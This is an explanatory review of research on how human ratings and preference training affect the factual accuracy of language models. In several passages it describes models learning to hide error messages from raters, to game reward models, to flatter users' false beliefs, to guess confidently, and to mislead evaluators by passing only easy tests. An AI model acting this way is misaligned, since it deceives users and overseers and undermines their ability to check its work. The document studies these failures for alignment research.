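Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If each rater has a 60% chance of spotting a given false claim, independently of the others, a majority of five raters will reject it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if every rater catches the same 60% of false claims and misses the rest, 101 raters will do no better than one.

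Comparisons work the same way. If a fifth of raters click at random and 70% of the others prefer the true answer, the true answer still wins with 66% of the choices, and a larger sample makes that result more certain. But if 60% of people believe that Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize, which was in Chemistry, was in Physics, a larger sample only measures the misconception more precisely. The standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 raters to 0.5 points with 10,000. The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these raters' choices will converge to a gap of about 0.41 in favor of "Physics".

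### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also share a blind spot because of what the system shows them. A chatbot that searches the web processes pages that its user never opens, but the user may still rate the answer thumbs up or down. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a model learns from such ratings in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their account, s is everything that happened and G(s) is the value a fully informed rater would give it. The actual rater sees only part of s, forms beliefs about the rest, and judges s by the average of G under those beliefs, written G_obs(s). The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G. If the same events always look the same to the rater, unlimited comparisons reveal G_obs up to a constant. Training then favours whatever makes G_obs highest.

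Raters overestimate a result when G_obs is above G and underestimate it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference model:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the model's results by more on average than the reference model's, and its results look better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the model's results by less on average than the reference model's, but its results are actually worse.

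Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if the top-rated model is not truly the best, and the truly best model is not tied with it for the top rating, then the top-rated model shows at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. The proof uses the fact that a model's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimation, minus the average underestimation. The top-rated model looks better than the truly best model but is worse, so overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for it. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

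One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried. Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time and that success, which always shows in the log, is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of no attempt, so the rater values the empty log at −1.

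| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Showing errors would get the best ratings only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 80%.

Distrust can cause the other failure, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up some real value to avoid looking bad. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on a long, detailed log that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater tends to assume that no message means no attempt, the assistant learns to produce the log every time.

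A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for some of this. In four small simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. But some of the information is missing from the ratings. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of the two versions, and a reward model could give the suppressed version an arbitrarily high score and still fit every rating.

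The theorem does not give the size of the harm, and it assumes that raters do not know how the model behaves. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors would rate it correctly on average without seeing anything, although Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Their examples concern actions rather than facts, but someone who rates a claim without checking it is in much the same position, because they cannot tell a wrong birthday from a right one just by reading it. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained on the judgements of hurried raters learned to mislead them.

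### Why guessing pays

Even a grader who recognises every error rewards guessing if, as in the usual tests, a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers can change this. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention 0. A model with probability q of being right scores on average

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

by answering, so answering beats abstaining when q > L/(1 + L).

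| Penalty L for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the first row holds whatever the model's beliefs. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one has a positive chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the 2025 version, they examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

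Human ratings lower the threshold further if raters miss errors. If raters approve 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the first example, the chance of approval is 0.4 + 0.55q. With an approval scoring 1 and a complaint −1, answering has a positive expected score once q exceeds 18%, compared with 50% for perfect raters. The developer would need to raise the penalty for a complaint to about 2.1 to restore the 50% threshold. Raters may also reward style. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that a reward model that favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications.

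The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two percentage points. If each error subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

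For the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, all made fewer errors this way. They also lost accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the method raised every model's score at every penalty for errors they tried, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

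This shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that they cause models to guess. A model may state a falsehood because past scores rewarded guessing or because it cannot tell that it lacks the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both causes but does not separate them experimentally. In an essay on the news site ScienceAlert, the academic Wei Xing argues that users prefer confident answers and that models need extra computation to assess their own certainty. If so, better benchmarks would leave the commercial incentive to guess in place. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves no room for a hedge such as "I would guess".

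A model may also fail to learn the behaviour that scores best. *KARL* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. For many questions, the sampled answers were all either wrong or abstentions, so training always favoured abstaining. Once every sample is an abstention, they all get the same reward and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives conditions for this kind of collapse and finds that a KL penalty may not prevent it. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

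Earlier researchers had also failed to train one model to adjust to whatever threshold the user states. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to GRPO, whose standard version divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one of four sampled answers is right and three are wrong, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 1, −9, −9 and −9 with a penalty of 9. After the division, both groups become about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the larger penalty makes no difference.

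He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise dominate training. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The training used questions with known answers, so the rewards did not contain the errors that human raters would add.

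### Who rates

Self-selection has a simple mathematical form. If satisfied readers click a thumb at rate a and dissatisfied readers at rate d, then

odds of thumbs-up among clicks = odds of satisfaction among all readers × a/d

Clicks measure only the share of users who like an answer multiplied by the share of those users who click. A poor answer can therefore produce the same data as a good answer that many users like without clicking, no matter how many clicks are collected.

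If a/d is the same for every answer, the distortion shifts the log-odds of a thumbs-up by the same amount everywhere, so the differences between a reward model's scores stay the same. But the ranking can change when people's willingness to click depends on the answer. Suppose 90% of readers are satisfied with a true but unwelcome answer and 70% with a flattering false one. For the true answer, 1% of satisfied readers and 10% of dissatisfied readers click. For the false answer, 5% of both groups click. Then 47% of the true answer's ratings are thumbs-up, compared with 70% of the false answer's, even though more readers were satisfied with the true one.

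Choosing raters who know the subject can also improve ratings. If only people who know about Nobel Prizes rate answers about Curie, they will make fewer errors than a random sample of people would.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

A reward model can score most answers correctly and still be dangerous to optimise against, because optimisation selects the answers it scores highest. Suppose that 50% of a language model's answers are true and score 1, 49% are false and score 0, and 1% are false but score 2 because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. A developer samples N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answer is true if at least one sample is true and none exploits the flaw, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

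| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the kept answer is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

At first, more sampling filters out ordinary errors. Later, it mostly selects answers that exploit the flaw in the reward, so factual precision falls while the average reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking that doesn't require the model to strategise. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. In the same example, the optimal model gives true answers 78% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.5, but only 0.2% when β is 0.1.

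### How preference training amplifies agreement

Training can amplify raters' bias towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts that express a false belief, such as "Curie won the 1911 prize in Physics, didn't she?" It proves that light optimisation makes agreement more common if answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Under heavier optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common.

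A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. If raters choose the answer that agrees with a false belief 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward about 0.2 higher. At a β of 0.1, the best model under the penalised reward multiplies its original odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 88% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 7%, so a model that already firmly rejected the false belief would still rarely agree with it.

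Shapira and colleagues predict the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers from raters' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they calculate the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, then average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward favours agreement exactly when this average log-odds is positive. It can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. If they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, yet the average log-odds is slightly negative.

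The researchers then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Keeping only the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, ratings from the person who wrote the prompt should be more biased towards agreement than ratings from someone else. In a deployed chatbot, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. They did not test this conjecture.

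Other theoretical work from 2026 also treats sycophancy as a predictable result of training. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) attributes it to feedback that rewards agreement, combined with a model of human preferences too simple to represent what people value. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, so developers should rely on negative constraints instead. The claim about preference data is right if raters share the bias, since collecting more of their choices will reproduce it. But constraints drawn from users' complaints would be unreliable when the model is accurate, because most complaints may then be about true claims.

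Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the 55% example, that penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. They did not test this minimal penalty in training, but they cite earlier work where a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires first establishing that the user's belief is false and then reliably detecting whether the answer agrees with it.

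## Studies of raters: which errors people catch and what sways them

A rater might approve the false claim that Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize was in Physics because they don't know better, could look it up but don't, or are judging something other than truth, such as how thorough the answer seems. These causes need different remedies, since access to a search engine doesn't help raters who never use it, and knowing the right answer makes little difference to raters who score answers for their tone.

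Several of the main studies date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that developers have long since replaced. Their findings about people probably still apply better than the error rates they reported, although the more fluent writing of newer models may make errors harder to spot.

### Raters who do not know

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how people judge paragraphs about misconceptions when they cannot use the internet. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the seeds are the spiciest part of a chilli pepper. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph refuting it and another defending it as persuasively as possible. The researchers sampled 4,096 versions of the defence and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then chose the better paragraph in each pair, which gave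 1,330 choices in all.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. In the hardest group, the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored the false paragraph higher than the refutation 45% of the time. When the true answer was a bare correction with no explanation, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time. Some of the misconceptions came from published collections and others from GPT-4. One of the researchers checked GPT-4's suggestions, but Sharma and colleagues accept that a few of the misconceptions may be true.

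Access to the web helps, but people still make many mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 crowdworkers to research 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and judge whether each was accurate. More careful raters had already labelled every sentence, and the researchers treated those labels as the truth. Individual crowdworkers matched them 75.1% of the time. Taking the most common verdict among the five or six ratings per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%. Five ratings would have given about 90% accuracy if raters had made their mistakes independently and every sentence had been equally difficult, so people evidently tended to fail on the same sentences. These figures combine two kinds of error, approving false sentences and rejecting accurate ones, so they do not show what share of the false sentences people caught.

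An AI system that searched the web for evidence on each claim was right 87.7% of the time, but it did worse than crowdworkers on the sentences it was least sure about. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the agreement among its verdicts to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the system was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' most common verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

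Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. The best was to show them the search results and quotations that the AI had found but not its verdict, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and made errors by following it. As raters improved with practice, seeing the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful.

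Later work also found that showing people an AI's answers can make them worse at correcting it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items with reliable reference answers. The items ranged from factual questions to plans for unsafe actions, and the researchers picked tasks at which AI models often fail. The most common answer in groups of three raters was right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Because people and the model failed on different items, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

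The researchers tried to capture some of that gain by showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy barely changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On one of the two factual datasets, accuracy over all items fell by 26.3 percentage points. Sonnet could not search the web, so it may have offered poor candidates there. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without isolating the causal effect of the assistance. In a second method, Gemini split each question into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers. Accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

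Both studies suggest that an assistant should give raters evidence and let them reach their own verdict. Raters who have already seen an AI's answer are less likely to catch its errors, and the developer most needs a human opinion when the AI is wrong.

### Raters who do not check

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers judged 1,500 answers from five models asked to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. The researchers told the workers to look for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

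| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest there. For every ten assertive answers that the researchers found faulty, the crowdworkers reported about one, compared with nearly six for cautious answers. These rates are rough, since the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But even for ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. The earlier numerical example, in which raters caught 60% of false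 claims, would be optimistic for raters like these.

Complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of answers that used long words and technical terms and in 5.1% of answers in simple language, a difference too small to be significant.

Training on such ratings could make the problem worse by making models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

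People seem to rely on the quality of the writing to decide whether to be suspicious. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of users who had encountered hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, named poor content quality as the main clue, which is missing when a falsehood is well written. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators likewise became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

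Experts do not always check either. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had ten experts assess answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three mentioned any given type of hallucination. Most missed false details in citations, although one noticed an error in their own name. When the experts reviewed the answers again with a list of possible errors, five found false citation details. The sample is small, and a second reading might have revealed some errors anyway, but a checklist is much cheaper than recruiting more experts.

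A checklist also changes how people rate the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had first looked for specific errors and from people who had not. The first group's scores corresponded more closely to the errors on the list. A developer who wants ratings to reflect accuracy could therefore ask about factual errors before asking for a score.

Developers can also check the facts in advance. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared the answers of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence, so neither had to know the facts or search for them. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model, where 1 is perfect. But this method works only for questions that someone has already researched, which excludes most of what users ask a chatbot.

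### Raters who judge something else

Factual errors have surprisingly little influence on the score when people give an answer a single overall rating. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less.

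People may still care about truth. Crowdworkers checked the answers for factual errors, but they overlook most of them, and people cannot lower a score for an error they have not noticed. Either way, the score contains little information about accuracy, so the effect on training is the same.

Asking separately about facts does not fully solve this, because a bad overall impression also affects the factual judgement. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Using those marks as feedback on individual claims would teach the model that true statements were false.

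Citations can sway people even when they do not support the answer's claims. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They gathered 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. In a Bradley-Terry model that included features of the answers, longer answers did better (coefficient 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209).

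For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. With either coefficient, an answer one unit ahead on the normalised count would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Visitors therefore seem to have rewarded citations without checking what was in them.

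This evidence is correlational. Answers with many citations may have had other qualities that the regression did not include, and the votes do not show which answers were true. Miroyan and colleagues did not test a remedy. A developer could subtract the estimated effect of citation count from each answer's score, but that would also penalize answers with good sources. Checking whether the cited pages support the claims, as the researchers did, would distinguish answers with good sources from those that only have many citations, if the language model doing the checking is reliable.

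Visitors were also slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia and slightly more likely to prefer those that cited social media or community blogs. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that Wikipedia articles are often too broad or too old for questions about current events, which may explain the pattern. Visitors were therefore not necessarily favoring worse sources.

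Raters may also reward answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a regression on the results to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. People were also more likely to choose the answer that GPT-4 judged more truthful. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

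*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this result further. It examines the same dataset and two others, using a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, as when a user states a true belief. This fits the finding of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favoured agreement with false beliefs on only some prompts.

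People may be more easily swayed when the answer flatters them personally. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, placed more trust in the models that gave them and thought those models less biased. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, judged answers to someone else's mistaken belief. None of these studies directly compared people rating answers to their own prompts with people rating answers to someone else's, so they do not test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about the first group.

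Sharma and colleagues tested a remedy on the reward model instead of on the raters. Before the model scored an answer, they inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation. When they used these scores to choose among many sampled answers, the results were less sycophantic than with the ordinary scores. But the reward model still has to distinguish true answers from false ones, and in the experiment with misconceptions the altered version did worse than an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when one existed.

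### Scores against pairwise choices

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether people judge more reliably by comparing than by scoring. Sixteen university students who knew both German and English scored 800 German-to-English machine translations of TED talks from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to test whether raters agreed with themselves. The first three rows of the table use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

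| | Five-point scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Gain in translation quality after training | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

Raters agreed with each other equally poorly in both formats. They agreed with themselves more when choosing between two translations than when giving scores, but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance. The researchers could correct the scores for strict and lenient raters by measuring each score against that person's own average and spread. This raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, and the figure of 0.51 in the table includes the same correction. Pairwise choices can't be corrected this way, and they were hard to make when the two translations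 were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether a translation system could learn from the feedback. They trained one reward model on the corrected scores and another on the choices, and used each to train a system. They measured the result with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the scores and to 27.8 with the choices. Noise in the ratings seems to have done little harm here, because simulated scores that a program calculated from human translations raised BLEU only to 28.2. Keeping just the eight most consistent raters greatly improved agreement but did not improve the translations further.

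The students had the German original in front of them, so they could check every translation without outside knowledge. Feedback from ordinary users can be much worse. The researchers describe an earlier project that collected 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, on a five-star scale, from users of an e-commerce site. Training on those ratings failed, but training on simulated feedback worked in the same setting, and the researchers attributed the difference to unreliable ratings. A later article, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), says that real feedback may be noisy enough to prevent learning altogether.

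The study shows that comparisons are not always more reliable than ratings, so a developer should measure rater agreement in both formats before choosing one. It does not settle which format is better for chatbots, because BLEU measures similarity to a reference translation rather than factual precision, and neural translation systems from 2018 differ greatly from today's language models.

Agreement remains low in some newer studies. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well 900 answers supported the user's agency, and each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 by Krippendorff's alpha. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since people may value different things. In *Search Arena*, three experts judged 100 pairs of answers and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitor's vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts were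 not necessarily right when they disagreed, since the visitor may have known what the question was really about.

High agreement can also be misleading. Hosking and colleagues measured their crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors at 0.64 by another measure, Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, and described this as good. Yet the crowdworkers missed most of the errors. A developer who keeps only the raters who agree with the majority may therefore remove a rater who looked the claim up.

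### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who never rate answers still scroll through them, point at them and read them. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a computer could infer people's opinions from this behavior. Crowdworkers chatted with models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 while a website recorded their mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. The dataset contains 1,336 interactions from 59 workers, who also rated the answers or chose between two of them.

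For 695 pairs of answers, a classifier that used the mouse and gaze records predicted the worker's choice 64% of the time. Reward models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all of the data, including the test data. With all the measurements, the classifier was right 61% of the time.

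Mouse records alone did slightly better than gaze records, at 63% against 61%. Mouse records were most informative for long answers, probably because people have to scroll to read them. Workers who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it, and they tended to spend more time on the answers they liked. On average they paid most attention to the beginning of an answer, and some barely read the answers. A worker may therefore give a good rating to an answer without reaching a false claim in its last paragraph.

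Such records remove the need to ask for ratings, but they reproduce any flaws in the preferences they predict. Workers who compared a new answer with the model's previous one chose the new one 70% of the time, which Chang and colleagues regard as a strong bias. To balance the data, they discarded some of the comparisons in which workers had chosen the new answer.

The study shows that the signal tracks preference, but it does not show that the signal tracks correctness, because nobody labelled the original answers as true or false. The researchers chose topics that the workers had heard of but did not know well, and told them to ask non-factual questions. Someone may read to the end because an answer is accurate, because it is entertaining, or because something in it looks wrong.

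The researchers checked factual accuracy only once, after training a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the predicted preferences. Workers searched the web and compared the model's answers to 30 prompts with its answers from before this stage of training. They judged the new answers more factual in 28% of comparisons and the old ones in 17%, with the rest tied. This difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

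## Training experiments with whole-answer ratings and user replies

A model trained on ratings should earn better ratings. Researchers have to check its answers against something other than raters' opinions to find out whether it also states fewer falsehoods, and many experiments have not done so. In those that have, raters' approval rose more reliably than the accuracy of the answers.

### InstructGPT and invented content

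The best-known early test is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to help improve GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and optimised the language model against it with PPO.

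The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For a measure closer to accuracy, they checked whether answers in tasks such as summarising a supplied article contained information that was missing from the source. GPT-3 invented content in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The contractors could spot inventions without outside knowledge because they had the source in front of them.

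Ratings don't explain all of InstructGPT's improvement, because the model had already learned to imitate human-written answers before it trained on rankings. Ouyang and colleagues' chart of the results shows an even lower rate of invention for the model that stopped after imitation. On this measure, imitation seems to have brought the improvement, and training on ratings seems to have undone part of it. Length may be part of the explanation, since on a different test the researchers suspected that the imitation-only model was writing very short or degenerate answers, which leave less room for invention.

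They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative more often than GPT-3 did. The paper reports a rate about twice as high in its introduction, while its results section describes the improvement as small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood, so some of InstructGPT's advantage in that version of the test came from declining to answer.

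InstructGPT also sometimes hedged on easy questions. OpenAI's researchers suspect that this happened because they had told the contractors who rated answers to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this. It was less careful about false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories from unnamed experts, although it added that no hard evidence supported them.

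### Chatbots that learned from conversations

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) asked crowdworkers what they wanted to talk about and collected their feedback as they chatted with models that could search the internet. The most effective way to use their good-or-bad labels was DIRECTOR, which adds a classifier to the language model. The chatbot then chooses each word based on both how likely it is and whether the classifier predicts it will lead to a good reply. This worked better than training on rewards or using the labels to choose among finished replies. Feedback on models with 3 billion parameters also helped improve one with 175 billion, so developers need not discard old feedback when switching to a larger model.

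Most chatbot replies get no rating, and a bad reply gives the chatbot nothing to imitate. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*. They trained a classifier on the available ratings and used it to label the unrated replies as good or bad. They also trained a "reply corrector" to turn bad replies into good ones. Adding the corrected replies to the training data improved the chatbot, and using good and bad replies together through DIRECTOR improved it further.

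Both projects aimed to improve conversation in general, which can happen without any change in factual precision. The classifier is also likely to learn users' false approvals, and a corrector without access to evidence can replace one false claim with another. These chatbots are now obsolete, but developers still use models to label unrated conversations and rewrite bad answers.

### Rising approval without rising accuracy

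Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly compared human approval with correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without telling them which were which.

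For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments in the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

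| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns give the rate of false approval on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the second reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

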